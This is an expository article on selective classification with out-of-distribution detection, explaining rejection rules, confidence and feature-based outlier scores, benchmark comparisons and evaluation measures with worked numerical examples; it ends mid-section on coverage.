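# Selective classification with out-of-distribution detection: when a classifier should decline to answer

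## Two reasons for a classifier to abstain

Selective classification with out-of-distribution detection (SCOD) is the problem of building a classifier that can decline to answer, and deciding when it should. A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Engineers train it on labelled examples, and by default it returns a label for every later input. This does harm when the input is of a familiar kind but so hard to classify that the label will probably be wrong, or when the input is so unlike the training examples that no label on the list is right. Research on the first situation is called selective classification, and research on the second is called out-of-distribution detection.

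Take a classifier for photographs of cats and dogs, the example with which Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024) introduce the subject in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*. A neural network of this kind computes one number for each label, the logit, and converts the logits into class probabilities with the softmax function:

p_i = exp(v_i) / (exp(v_1) + … + exp(v_L))

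Here v_i is the logit of label i and L is the number of labels. Xia and Bouganis explain in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) that training pushes these outputs towards the true probability of each label given the input. It does so only for inputs like the training examples.

Suppose a blurred photograph of an animal that could be a cat or a dog produces logits of 1.1 for cat and 1.0 for dog. The softmax turns these into about 52% and 48%, which reflects the uncertainty fairly. Now suppose an aeroplane produces logits of −3 for cat and −7 for dog. Both are low, but the softmax depends only on the difference between them, so it returns 98% for cat. The two probabilities must sum to one, which leaves none for "neither". Some aeroplanes will instead get probabilities near 50%, like the blurred animal. But Narasimhan and colleagues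 cite earlier findings that standard classifiers can make high-confidence predictions even on completely arbitrary inputs.

The blurred animal and the aeroplane come from different sources. Write P_in for the distribution that produced the labelled training data; inputs from it are in-distribution (ID). Inputs from any other distribution, written P_out, are out-of-distribution (OOD), and in the standard setting none of the training labels is correct for them. A deployed classifier receives a mixture of both:

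P_te = π · P_in + (1 − π) · P_out

P_te is the distribution of test inputs, and π is the share of those inputs that are ID. Xia and Bouganis note that the practitioner cannot control π and will probably know very little about it.

### Three problem statements

Narasimhan and colleagues use the same notation for selective classification, OOD detection and SCOD. A classifier h assigns the label h(x) to the input x. A rejector r determines whether the system returns that label (r(x) = 0) or abstains (r(x) = 1).

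In selective classification the aim is to make the fewest errors on accepted inputs while rejecting no more than a fixed share, the rejection budget b_rej:

minimise P_in(y ≠ h(x), r(x) = 0) subject to P_in(r(x) = 1) ≤ b_rej

The letter y stands for the true label. Only P_in appears, so the formula contains no aeroplanes at all. (An earlier version of the problem measures the error rate among accepted inputs instead of the joint probability above. Narasimhan and colleagues show that both versions have the same optimal solution.)

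In OOD detection the aim is to accept the fewest outliers while rejecting no more than a share b_fpr of the ID inputs:

minimise P_out(r(x) = 0) subject to P_in(r(x) = 1) ≤ b_fpr

An OOD detector's score does not depend on the classifier h, so it is the same whether h labels a cat correctly or incorrectly.

SCOD puts both kinds of failure into one objective and counts every rejected input, familiar or not, against one budget:

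minimise (1 − c_fn) · P_in(y ≠ h(x), r(x) = 0) + c_fn · P_out(r(x) = 0) subject to P_te(r(x) = 1) ≤ b_rej

The weight c_fn, between 0 and 1, sets how much accepting an outlier counts in the objective. Each term of the objective is a rate within its own distribution, so the effect of c_fn on individual inputs depends on how common outliers are. Suppose 1,000 photographs arrive, 800 of animals and 200 of aeroplanes, and the classifier mislabels 80 of the animals. A rejector that could identify every bad input would need a budget of 28% to reject all 280. With a budget of 20%, it has to choose among them. Rejecting one more mislabelled animal lowers the objective by (1 − c_fn)/800, and rejecting one more aeroplane lowers it by c_fn/200. The two gains are equal at c_fn = 0.2, which is the share of outliers in the stream, and above that value the rejector turns away aeroplanes first. Setting c_fn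 to 0.5 gives the two terms equal weight but makes each accepted aeroplane count four times as much as each accepted mislabelled animal.

Xia and Bouganis instead assign a loss to each accepted input: 0 if it is ID and the label is right, β if it is ID and the label is wrong, and 1 − β if it is OOD. They then average this loss over the accepted inputs. When β is one half, the two mistakes do count equally. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) gives a third formulation, in which the rejector can accept an input with some probability between 0 and 1. This formulation includes ordinary selective classification as the special case without outliers.

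### Where each problem draws its line

Xia and Bouganis use losses that divide test inputs into three groups. The problems differ in which of these groups the classifier should accept and which it should reject.

| Group of inputs | Example | Selective classification | OOD detection | SCOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified ID | sharp photograph of a cat, labelled "cat" | accept | accept | accept |
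| Misclassified ID | blurred photograph of a dog, labelled "cat" | reject | accept | reject |
| OOD | aeroplane, labelled "cat" | does not arise | reject | reject |

The two older tasks differ on the middle row. Rejecting the blurred dog is a mistake in OOD detection, because the photograph does show one of the known animals. But it doesn't harm the user, since the label would have been wrong. Xia and Bouganis observe that under SCOD, a score no longer needs to separate misclassified ID inputs from outliers, but it is important that it separates right from wrong predictions on ID inputs.

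The rows describe an ideal, because the rejector has only the input, and we find out whether a label is wrong only later, if at all. In practice, the rejector can reject only inputs that are *likely* to belong in the lower two rows. The boundary between the first two rows also depends on the classifier. A better classifier would move some of the same blurred dog photographs from the second row to the first.

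### From the reject option to SCOD

The idea of letting a recognition system withhold its answer goes back to the 1950s. Chow (1957) treated character recognition as a statistical decision problem and assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes an optimal rejection rule and a general relation between the probabilities of error and rejection. The rule withholds the label when the largest class probability is below a threshold. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) derives the effect of rejections on known bounds for a classifier's error.

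Chow's rule cannot detect an input from an unknown class. In *A family of measures for best top-n class-selective decision rules*, Le Capitaine and Frélicot (2012) credit Dubuisson and Masson (1993) with the first remedy, a second threshold on the mixture density. This density measures how common an input is under all the known classes combined. Dubuisson and Masson called rejection below this threshold "distance rejection" and distinguished it from the "ambiguity rejection" of Chow and his successors. The idea may be somewhat older, since *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), lists a 1985 paper by Dubuisson and co-workers among its sources.

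*On-board diagnosis of car catalytic converters using statistical pattern recognition* (Boatas, Dubuisson and Dillies-Peltier, 1999) describes a system that used both kinds of rejection. It was meant to detect when a car's converter had aged so far that emissions would exceed the permitted threshold. The researchers had sensor data from only one fresh converter and one aged to exactly that point, because data from the stages in between would have required long and expensive ageing runs on engine benches. Their system assigned a measurement to "good" or "bad" only if the probability of that class exceeded 0.7, and otherwise rejected it as ambiguous. If the estimated density at the measurement was below 0.02, the system rejected it as unknown. They then marked off two regions within the unknown, one for converters that were partly worn but presumably still good and one for converters worse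 than the bad reference. The results were preliminary, with false-alarm rates still to be measured in road and endurance tests. The design covered both reasons to abstain more than two decades before the term SCOD existed, but it had two thresholds and no common objective for trading one kind of rejection against the other.

Hendrickx and colleagues make the same division under the names ambiguity rejection and novelty rejection, which are still in use, for instance in *Classification with Reject Option* (2025). They describe two causes of ambiguity that more training data will not always remove. The features may not determine the label, as with the blurred animal, or the true relation may be too complicated for the chosen type of model, as when a straight line has to separate classes with a curved border. Causes of novelty include situations that the training set never covered, broken sensors,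 inputs built to mislead the classifier, and gradual change in the world after training. The two kinds of rejection also tend to happen in different parts of a system. A novelty rejector can be a stand-alone filter in front of the classifier, since it only needs to compare the input with the training data, whereas ambiguity rejection usually relies on the classifier's own output.

Research on deep neural networks split the same way. One group of researchers ranked predictions on ID inputs by how likely they were to be right, and called this selective classification, misclassification detection or failure prediction. Another group tried to separate ID inputs from the rest, and called this OOD detection or open-set recognition (recognition when inputs may belong to classes absent from training). Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021), in *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep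 Neural Networks*, argued that these were fundamentally one problem, which they called unknown detection. Their example is a classifier for tigers and lions that also receives leopards, which resemble the known classes, and cars, which do not. They apply "unknown" to single inputs rather than classes, so a tiger that the classifier takes for a lion counts as unknown, just as a car does.

Xia and Bouganis took up this task in 2022 and renamed it SCOD, to stress that the goal is good classification and that outliers matter because predictions on them incur a loss. In *The Devil Is in the Wrongly-Classified Samples*, Cen, Luan and colleagues (2023) approached it from open-set recognition and called it unified open-set recognition, crediting the proposal to Kim and colleagues. All three names refer to the same division of inputs, shown in the last column of the table above.

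Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, find that most work still treats detecting misclassifications and detecting out-of-distribution inputs as independent tasks. Their example of a system that needs both is a fire and smoke detector, which should not mistake fog or steam for smoke and should also detect when its reading of a real scene is doubtful. They give such a system two scores, each with its own threshold, and it answers only if the input passes both. The same separation appears in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024), which compares sixteen methods, all built for ambiguity rejection. These methods correctly reject inputs near the learned border between classes but have difficulty when the test inputs come from a different distribution than the training data.

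### What abstaining leads to, and what it costs

A rejected input usually goes to someone or something else. Hendrickx and colleagues have a human expert in mind, Kim and colleagues would ask the user to intervene, and Le Capitaine and Frélicot mention a second classifier as an alternative to human inspection. *Learning with Rejection* gives two examples of what may follow a rejection: an additional medical test, or the routing of a telephone call to a customer representative. Such steps are often easier to accept than a wrong answer, but they add up. Hendrickx and colleagues count time saved among the benefits of a reject option, provided that people have to step in for only a small number of cases. A system that rejects everything makes no errors, but it also saves no time. A budget such as b_rej suits an organisation whose reviewers can look at only a fixed number of inputs a day. With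 such a budget, however, a surge of outliers can use up the reviewers' time and leave none for the blurred animals.

SCOD has one reject option for both reasons, and Xia and Bouganis see no need to tell misclassified ID inputs from outliers, because both should be rejected. They are right as far as the decision to accept is concerned, but the distinction may still matter after an input is rejected. Le Capitaine and Frélicot return a short list of candidate labels for an ambiguous input, which saves a reviewer some work, and an empty list for an outlier, which avoids misleading suggestions. Boatas and colleagues suggest checking whether inputs rejected as unknown form groups, from which the system could learn new classes.

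The loss assigned to a rejection also affects the two reasons differently. Suppose a wrong label has a loss of 1, a right label 0 and a rejection C_r. With M labels, the most probable one has a probability of at least 1/M, so the best guess for an ID input is wrong with a probability of at most 1 − 1/M. Boatas and colleagues point out that ambiguity rejection never occurs if C_r is higher than this limit, which is 1/2 for cats and dogs. For an aeroplane, however, every label is wrong, so abstaining gives a lower loss whenever C_r is below 1. If C_r is 0.6, the system should label even the most blurred animal but reject the aeroplane, provided that it can tell them apart.

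## The scores each task uses

### Chow's rule for familiar inputs

Suppose again that a wrong label has a loss of 1, a right label 0 and a rejection C_r. If the system answers an ID input with its most probable label, the expected loss is the probability that this label is wrong. This probability is the conditional error:

e(x) = 1 − max_y P_in(y | x)

If the system abstains, the loss is C_r whatever the true label is. Abstaining is therefore better when e(x) > C_r, which is the same as

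max_y P_in(y | x) < 1 − C_r

This is Chow's rule. With C_r = 0.2, the system answers when the top class probability is at least 80%. If the top class for a photograph is "cat" with a probability of 70%, the system abstains, because answering would lose 0.3 on average and abstaining loses 0.2.

A rejection budget leads to the same ordering of inputs. Each rejection uses an equal share of the budget and prevents e(x) errors on average, so the rejector should reject inputs in decreasing order of conditional error until the budget runs out. Narasimhan and colleagues weight errors by 1 − c_in and rejections by c_in, so C_r becomes c_in / (1 − c_in) in their notation.

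### Softmax scores and trained rejectors

Nobody knows P_in(y | x), so engineers put the softmax output p in its place. The maximum softmax probability (MSP), max_i p_i, is the direct substitute in Chow's rule. Two other scores use all the class probabilities instead of just the largest:

softmax entropy: H = −(p_1 log p_1 + … + p_L log p_L)

DOCTOR: D = 1 − (p_1² + … + p_L²)

DOCTOR, by Granese and colleagues (2021), detects misclassified inputs. If the softmax output is accurate, D is the probability that a label drawn at random from that output is wrong. High values of H and D are reasons to reject.

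MSP, entropy and DOCTOR put all inputs in the same order when there are two labels, but their orders can differ when there are three. Suppose a classifier for cats, dogs and rabbits gives one photograph the probabilities (0.55, 0.45, 0) and another (0.60, 0.20, 0.20). The entropies are 0.69 and 0.95, and the DOCTOR scores are 0.495 and 0.56, so a classifier using either score would reject the second photograph first. If the softmax probabilities are exact, however, the second photograph's label has a 40% chance of being wrong, against 45% for the first. MSP gives the right order in that case and no other score can improve on it, so entropy and DOCTOR can do better only where the softmax probabilities are inaccurate.

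Some researchers train the rejector together with the classifier. SelectiveNet, by Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), has an additional output w(x) between 0 and 1 that determines whether the network answers. Its main training objective is

(average of w(x) · loss(x)) / (average of w(x)) + λ · max(0, c − average of w(x))²

Here c is the target coverage, and λ sets the penalty for falling short of it. Lowering w(x) on inputs with a high loss reduces the first term, but the penalty prevents training from lowering w(x) everywhere.

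Mozannar and Sontag (2020) add "reject" to the list of labels and train with a cost-sensitive softmax loss. When every rejection has the loss C_r, an example with true label y contributes

−log p_y − (1 − C_r) · log p_reject

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, this loss is lowest when each p_y is proportional to P_in(y | x) and p_reject is proportional to 1 − C_r. "Reject" then has the highest probability exactly when every P_in(y | x) is below 1 − C_r, which is Chow's rule. With limited data, a network trained with the extra label may approximate this rule better or worse than a threshold on MSP does.

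### Why miscalibration matters

A classifier is calibrated if its label is right for 90% of the inputs to which it gives a top probability of 90%, and likewise at every other level. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, prove that MSP is an optimal score for selective classification under this condition. They cite earlier findings that modern neural classifiers tend to be poorly calibrated. Suppose the loss for rejecting an input, C_r, is 0.1, so the system answers when the top probability is above 90%. If the classifier gives a top probability of 95% to a set of inputs but is right on only 80% of them, the system will answer them all at an expected loss of 0.2 per input, twice the loss of rejecting them.

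A common fix is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant. With two labels, this changes the confidence values but not the ranking of the inputs, because it divides every difference between the two logits by the same constant. It therefore helps a system with a fixed C_r but not one with a rejection budget, which needs only the ranking. With more labels, temperature scaling can also change the ranking by MSP. The ranking by logit margin (the largest logit minus the second largest) stays the same for any number of labels. Heng and Soh found that the margin generally did better than MSP, though their experiments centre on inputs whose appearance has changed but whose labels are still familiar.

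Ranking inputs in the wrong order is a separate problem. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, divides how far a selective classifier falls short of a perfect ordering into five sources of error, and concludes that calibration alone cannot fix ranking errors. One remedy in the thesis is to compare predictions from several versions of the network saved at different points in training, and to abstain when they are unstable.

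### Confidence thresholds and groups

A classifier can be well calibrated on average and still be far too confident on one part of the population. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied what a confidence threshold does in such cases. They used five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text on which earlier work had found classifiers relying on misleading cues. In chest X-rays, for example, patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to rely on the tube and miss untreated patients. They divided each dataset into groups by label and cue, then raised the threshold step by step.

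As the classifier abstained more, average accuracy on the accepted inputs rose on all five datasets, but accuracy on the weakest group often rose little or not at all. On MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% on the weakest group and from 77% to 95% on the next weakest, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 points. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise hair colour in photographs, accuracy on the weakest group fell. Results for the other three datasets were mixed.

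Jones and colleagues analyze the margin, which is a prediction's confidence, made positive if the label is right and negative if it is wrong. A threshold τ removes predictions with margins between −τ and τ. For a broad class of symmetric margin distributions, they prove that accuracy on the remaining predictions rises with τ if it starts at 50% or more and falls if it starts lower. For example, suppose margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. In a group with mean 1, a threshold of τ = 1 raises accuracy from 84% to 96%. In a group with mean −0.25, it lowers accuracy from 40% to 32%, because more of the confident predictions are wrong than right.

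Jones and colleagues tested a remedy that changed the classifier's training but not the score. They minimised the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss, which made accuracy more equal across groups before any abstention. Raising the threshold then improved accuracy for the weakest groups too. This training requires group labels in the data, which many organisations don't have. All five datasets had known misleading cues, so the gaps between groups may be smaller elsewhere.

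### The density ratio for outliers

For OOD detection, with its limit b_fpr on the share of rejected ID inputs, the optimal rule follows from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result of 1933 about choosing between two hypotheses, which here are that x came from P_in and that it came from P_out. Define the density ratio

g(x) = P_out(x) / P_in(x)

and reject x when g(x) > t, with t set so that the rule rejects exactly b_fpr of the ID inputs.

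No rule that rejects the same share of ID inputs accepts fewer outliers than the ratio rule. Any other such rule rejects some set R that the ratio rule accepts, and accepts some set S that the ratio rule rejects. Because both rules reject the same share of ID inputs, R and S contain the same share m of them. The ratio is at most t in R, so R contains at most a share t · m of the outliers. The ratio is above t in S, so S contains at least a share t · m. The other rule therefore accepts at least as many outliers as the ratio rule.

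Suppose, for example, that sharp animal pictures make up 70% of the ID inputs and 5% of the outliers, blurred pictures 25% and 15%, and pictures full of sky 5% and 80%. The ratios of outlier share to ID share are 0.07, 0.6 and 16. If the rejector may turn away 5% of the ID inputs, it should reject the sky pictures, which removes 80% of the outliers. Rejecting blurred pictures up to the same 5% limit would remove only 3%.

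This task depends only on how the score orders inputs. Heng and Soh note that any increasing function of the optimal ratio, such as its logarithm, is therefore an equally good score, since it leads to the same decisions once the threshold is adjusted. But the ratio depends on P_out, which is unknown. A threshold on P_in alone, like the one Dubuisson and Masson proposed in 1993, gives the right order if the outliers are spread evenly over all possible inputs, but real outliers seldom are. For a classifier of cats and dogs, a stream of foxes and one of aeroplanes give different ratios for the same input, even though P_in is the same.

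### Scores that stand in for the ratio

MSP was also the first widely used OOD score for deep networks. *SABRE* (2026) describes how MSP (2017) was followed by ODIN (2018), which adds temperature scaling and a small change to the input, and by the energy score (2020). Other researchers based their scores on the network's features instead of its outputs. The features are the vector z = (z_1, …, z_d) in the last hidden layer, from which the network computes its logits as v = Wz + b, where W and b are learned.

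| Score | Formula | What it uses | Value for a likely outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | max_i v_i | largest logit | low |
| Energy | log(exp(v_1) + … + exp(v_L)) | all logits | low |
| Feature L1 norm | sum of the absolute values of z_1, …, z_d | size of the features | low |
| Residual | ‖z_⊥‖ | features, and the main directions of the training features | high |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | ‖z − z_(k)‖ | features, and stored features of training examples | high |
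| Mahalanobis distance | min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c) | features, and the mean of each class with a shared covariance | high |

(Some papers put a minus sign in front of the energy, so that outliers get high values.) Maximum logit and energy preserve something that the softmax discards, namely how high the logits are overall. Compare the aeroplane from the introduction with a sharp photograph of a cat that has logits of 7 and 3:

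| Photograph | Logits | MSP | Entropy | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp cat | 7, 3 | 0.982 | 0.090 | 7 | 7.02 |
| Aeroplane | −3, −7 | 0.982 | 0.090 | −3 | −2.98 |

The softmax output is the same for both photographs, so no score computed from it can separate them. The energies differ by 10. In general, the logarithm of MSP equals the maximum logit minus the energy, and adding a constant to all logits raises both terms equally, so MSP does not change. But energy cannot separate the cat from an aeroplane whose logits are just as high.

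The remaining scores in the first table use the features. One is the L1 norm of the feature vector. Another is the Residual, which is the length of z_⊥, the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main subspace of the ID data. Suppose a network has only two features, and its training examples all lie near the point (3, 3) on the diagonal line z_1 = z_2. An input at (5, 1) has an L1 norm of 6, the same as the point (3, 3), so the L1 norm doesn't distinguish it from the training examples. The Residual does, because the main subspace here is the diagonal, and the part of (5, 1) outside it is (2, −2), which has a length of 2.83.

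An input at (9, 9) lies on the diagonal, so its Residual is zero, and its L1 norm of 18 makes it look more familiar than the training examples. But it is about 8.5 from the nearest training example, and that distance would show that it is unfamiliar. Many implementations first scale all feature vectors to length 1, which makes (9, 9) and (3, 3) the same point, so distance no longer separates them. In the table, z_(k) is the k-th nearest training example, and the engineer chooses k.

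None of these scores is a density ratio. An energy of −2.98 is in the units of the network's logits and does not mean that the aeroplane is that many times more probable under P_out than under P_in. Nearest-neighbour distance is closer to a density, since distances are short where training examples are dense, but it reflects only P_in. The Mahalanobis distance is related to the log density of the nearest class if each class has a normal distribution with the same covariance. Its *relative* variant subtracts the distance to a single normal distribution fitted to all classes together. The result has the form of a log ratio, but the distribution that stands in for P_out is fitted to the same ID data. OOD detection alone needs only a score that puts inputs in the right order, but a rule that weighs the ratio against the conditional error also needs the ratio's scale.

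### Which scores lead on current benchmarks

Most of the scores in use are post-hoc, which means that engineers can add them to a finished classifier without retraining it. The usual measure is FPR95, the share of outliers that the detector accepts at the threshold where it accepts 95% of ID inputs. (The name treats an accepted outlier as the false positive, whereas b_fpr counts rejected ID inputs.)

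*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 21 post-hoc scores on 56 versions of ResNet-50, a common image classifier. All 56 were trained on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photograph collection, but with different methods. SCALE, which rescales the features before computing the energy, had the best average rank, 5.15 out of 21. GRAM, which uses feature statistics from many layers, came second with 6.54. MSP was among the lower-ranked scores.

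The ranking depends heavily on the classifier. Krumpl and colleagues attribute 21% of the variation in results to the particular pairing of score and classifier, more than to either alone. SCALE works best on classifiers with the original training method and loses much of its advantage on some newer ones. GRAM loses less than 2% on average. The researchers recommend scores based on distances or feature statistics for classifiers with advanced training, and the leading scores on established benchmarks for ordinary classifiers.

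The Mahalanobis distance has also improved. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that it worked well on some classifiers and badly on others of similar accuracy. On NINCO, a set of outliers for ImageNet, it accepted 31.3% of the outliers with one network and 58.2% with another. They traced the failures to the length of the feature vectors, which varied far more than a normal distribution with shared covariance would allow. On the affected networks, inputs with short feature vectors got scores typical of ID inputs whether they were ID or not, and these inputs included plain black images. Müller and Hein's only change is to scale every vector to length 1 before fitting the distribution, and they report consistent gains across 44 classifiers. They also show that outliers do not have smaller features in networks in general, an assumption the feature L1 norm relies on.

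An independent comparison supports the correction. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, tested 21 post-hoc scores on eight image classifiers, and Mahalanobis++ or its relative variant had the lowest FPR95 on six of them. The lead was small, though: 2.1 points over the next best score on ResNet-50. With one strong classifier and fourteen older sets of outliers, some form of the Mahalanobis distance was best on seven sets, and five other scores were best on the other seven. Krumpl and colleagues did not test the corrected versions, so their ranking does not contradict this comparison.

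The outliers in Fi-ImageNet-1k are unusually hard. They are 655 photographs from ImageNet's validation set that show none of the 1,000 classes, although the original annotators gave each one of those labels. One example is a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, labelled as an electric ray. The best combination of classifier and score accepted 64.4% of these photographs. On NINCO, another of the classifiers, with its best score, accepted 16.9% of the outliers. A low FPR95 on an easier set is therefore weak evidence that a method will reject outliers that resemble the known classes.

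Researchers keep proposing new scores, usually claiming the best results for them. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports an FPR95 on ImageNet 2.59 points below the second-best score, but neither of the large comparisons above included its method. *TriScore* (2026), which combines energy with two other signals, still has MSP, maximum logit and energy among its 15 baselines.

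### Scores for vision-language models

A vision-language model such as CLIP learns from captioned images to place images and text in one space, where an image lies close to text that describes it. The model classifies an image by comparing it with the class names. *NegRefine* (2025) describes zero-shot OOD detection as finding outliers with only such a model and the class names, without any training images.

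The basic score, MCM, is MSP in this new setting. The system divides each similarity by a small constant τ, applies the softmax over the class names and takes the largest result. NegLabel adds a list of negative labels, names of things that are not among the classes. Its score is

s(x) = A / (A + B)

where A is the sum of exp(similarity / τ) over the class names and B is the same sum over the negative labels. Suppose an aeroplane has a similarity of 0.25 to "cat", 0.20 to "dog" and 0.30 to the negative label "aeroplane", with τ = 0.01. MCM gives 99.3% for cat, much as the ordinary softmax did. The NegLabel score is 0.7%, and the detector rejects the image. In practice the list contains thousands of names, which NegLabel divides at random into groups, as *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes.

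The NegLabel score always rises with A / B, so it puts inputs in the same order as a ratio of familiarity to unfamiliarity. It is still a ratio of similarities and not of densities, but its denominator contains a guess about what the outliers will be. Rozumnyi and colleagues measured how much that guess matters, using eight vision-language models on Fi-ImageNet-1k:

| Negative labels | Average FPR95 |
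|---|---|
| None (best of seven scores for each model) | 77.8% |
| Dictionary words far from the class names | 74.6% |
| Near relatives of each class, listed by a language model | 58.6% |
| The correct names of the outliers | 13.8% |

The dictionary words help little because NegLabel picks words unlike the classes, and these outliers closely resemble the classes. The lowest rate for any single model without the correct names was 51.2%, also below the best result of the ordinary classifiers. The detector in the last row couldn't be used in practice because its list comes from the test set. But every row uses the same models and images, so the 45-point difference between the last two rows comes entirely from knowing which outliers to expect.

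## How performance on the joint task is measured

Researchers usually test an OOD detector on one collection of ID inputs and one of outliers, and measure how well its score separates them. The standard summary is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted (the true positive rate, TPR) against the share of outliers accepted (the false positive rate, FPR) as the threshold moves. The area equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen ID input as more familiar than a randomly chosen outlier, with ties counted as half. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and a random one has 0.5. FPR95, used for the benchmarks in the previous section, is the FPR when the TPR is 95%.

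Neither measure depends on whether the classifier labels the ID inputs correctly. This makes them unreliable guides to SCOD, as a small example shows.

### Two scorers and ten inputs

Suppose a test set contains six ID inputs that the classifier labels correctly, two ID inputs that it mislabels, and two outliers. Two scorers rank them from most to least confident:

| Scorer | Accepted first | Accepted next | Accepted last |
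|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 correct ID | 2 outliers | 2 misclassified ID |
| B | 2 misclassified ID | 6 correct ID | 2 outliers |

Eight ID inputs and two outliers form 16 pairs. B ranks the ID input higher in all 16, so its OOD AUROC is 1.0. A ranks it higher only in the 12 pairs where the ID input is correctly classified, so its AUROC is 0.75. The gap in FPR95 is wider. To accept at least 95% of eight ID inputs, a detector must accept all eight. At the threshold where this happens, A also accepts both outliers and B accepts neither, so FPR95 is 100% for A and 0% for B.

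At 60% coverage, the system answers six of the ten inputs. With A, it answers the six correctly classified inputs and makes no errors. With B, it answers the two misclassified inputs and four correctly classified ones, so it errs on two of six, which makes B the worse choice here even though it is the perfect OOD detector.

Xia and Bouganis calculate two AUROCs, both with correctly classified ID inputs as the positive class. The negative class is misclassified ID inputs in the first and outliers in the second. A gets 1.0 on both, while B gets 0 on the first and 1.0 on the second, which shows that B fails on misclassified ID inputs and not on outliers.

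However, A is not better than B at every coverage. At 80% coverage, both systems make two mistakes in eight answers. A accepts two outliers, while B misclassifies two in-distribution inputs, so B is preferable if accepting an outlier does more harm than misclassifying an in-distribution input. A joint measure therefore needs a weight for each kind of mistake, and either a fixed threshold or a way of averaging over thresholds.

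### Three areas under a curve

Narasimhan and colleagues average over coverage. If the system has accepted C correct ID inputs, M misclassified ones and O outliers, its risk is

((1 − c_fn) · M + c_fn · O) / (C + M + O)

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AUC-RC) averages the risk over all levels of coverage, and lower values are better. In most of the experiments, c_fn, the weight on accepted outliers, is 0.75, so an accepted outlier counts three times as much as an accepted misclassification. At that weight, A has an AUC-RC of 0.069 and B has 0.145. B would have the lower AUC-RC only if c_fn were above about 0.9.

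The formula counts individual inputs, while the SCOD objective uses rates within each distribution. At a given coverage, the same rejector scores best on both if the test set has as many outliers as ID inputs, but the best rejector may differ with any other mixture.

Xia and Bouganis use the area under the risk-recall curve (AURR). Risk is the average loss described in the introduction, with the weight β for misclassifications, and recall is the share of correctly classified ID inputs that the system accepts. With β = 0.5, A has an AURR of 0, because it accepts all six correct inputs before making any mistake, and B has 0.20. AURR is only suitable for comparing scores on the same classifier, because recall doesn't measure how many inputs the classifier labeled correctly. Xia and Bouganis note that a classifier that is right on just one input has a perfect AURR if that input gets the highest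 confidence.

The third measure comes from Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*. They define the SCOD risk as

(1 − α) · (error rate among accepted ID inputs) + α · FPR

Here α is the relative penalty for accepting outliers. The curve of SCOD risk against TPR shows, for each minimum TPR, the lowest risk among the thresholds that accept at least that share of ID inputs. AuSRT is the area under this curve.

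With α = 0.5, A has an AuSRT of 0.150 and B has 0.125, so B does better on this measure. B can meet any minimum TPR by accepting all eight ID inputs and no outliers, at a risk of 0.5 · 2/8 = 0.125. A's risk is zero when the minimum is 75% or less. Above that, it must accept both outliers before another ID input, and its risk jumps to 0.57 and then to 0.625. A would have the lower AuSRT if α were below about 0.45.

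| Measure | What varies along the curve | What must stay fixed in a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| AUC-RC | share of all inputs accepted | share of outliers, c_fn |
| AURR | share of correctly classified ID inputs accepted | share of outliers, β, the classifier |
| AuSRT | minimum share of ID inputs accepted | α |

Comparing systems on any of the three measures also requires testing them on the same ID data and on outliers from the same source. An average over thresholds can rank a system higher even if it is worse at the threshold an organisation will use. For example, AUC-RC ranks A above B at c_fn = 0.75, but an organisation that can reject only 20% of its inputs should choose B.

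### How the share of outliers drives AUC-RC

Narasimhan and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs in 100 classes, and used SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, as outliers. They then varied the share of outliers in the test set. The second column of the table gives the AUC-RC of MSP with c_fn = 0.75. The third column gives the lowest possible AUC-RC at that share, which would require a classifier that makes no errors and a scorer that ranks every outlier last.

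| Share of outliers | AUC-RC of MSP | Lowest possible AUC-RC |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.063 | 0.000 |
| 25% | 0.166 | 0.026 |
| 50% | 0.307 | 0.115 |
| 75% | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| 99% | 0.731 | 0.708 |

The value for MSP rises more than elevenfold, although the classifier, the score and the two image collections are the same in every row. Even a perfect system would get a much worse value as outliers become more common. If s is their share, such a system makes no mistakes until coverage passes 1 − s, but it then has only outliers left to accept. Averaging the risk over all levels of coverage gives the third column:

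c_fn · (s + (1 − s) · ln(1 − s))

When 99% of examples are outliers, a random ranking would have an AUC-RC of about 0.74, so the worst sensible result is close to the best possible one. The twelve methods that Narasimhan and colleagues compared all scored between 0.719 and 0.732 in this setting, and between 0.205 and 0.312 with 50% outliers. An AUC-RC of 0.3 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the share of outliers and c_fn.

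The share of outliers can also reverse the ranking of two scores. MSP does better than energy at 1% outliers (0.063 against 0.071) and worse at 50% (0.307 against 0.282). Xia and Bouganis likewise found that the order of methods changed with the share of outliers and with β. A benchmark with equal numbers of ID inputs and outliers may therefore rank the wrong score first for a system that rarely receives outliers.

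### What a limit on ID acceptance avoids and gives up

Coverage depends on the share of outliers because it mixes two acceptance rates. In the notation of the introduction, where π is the share of ID inputs,

coverage = π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR

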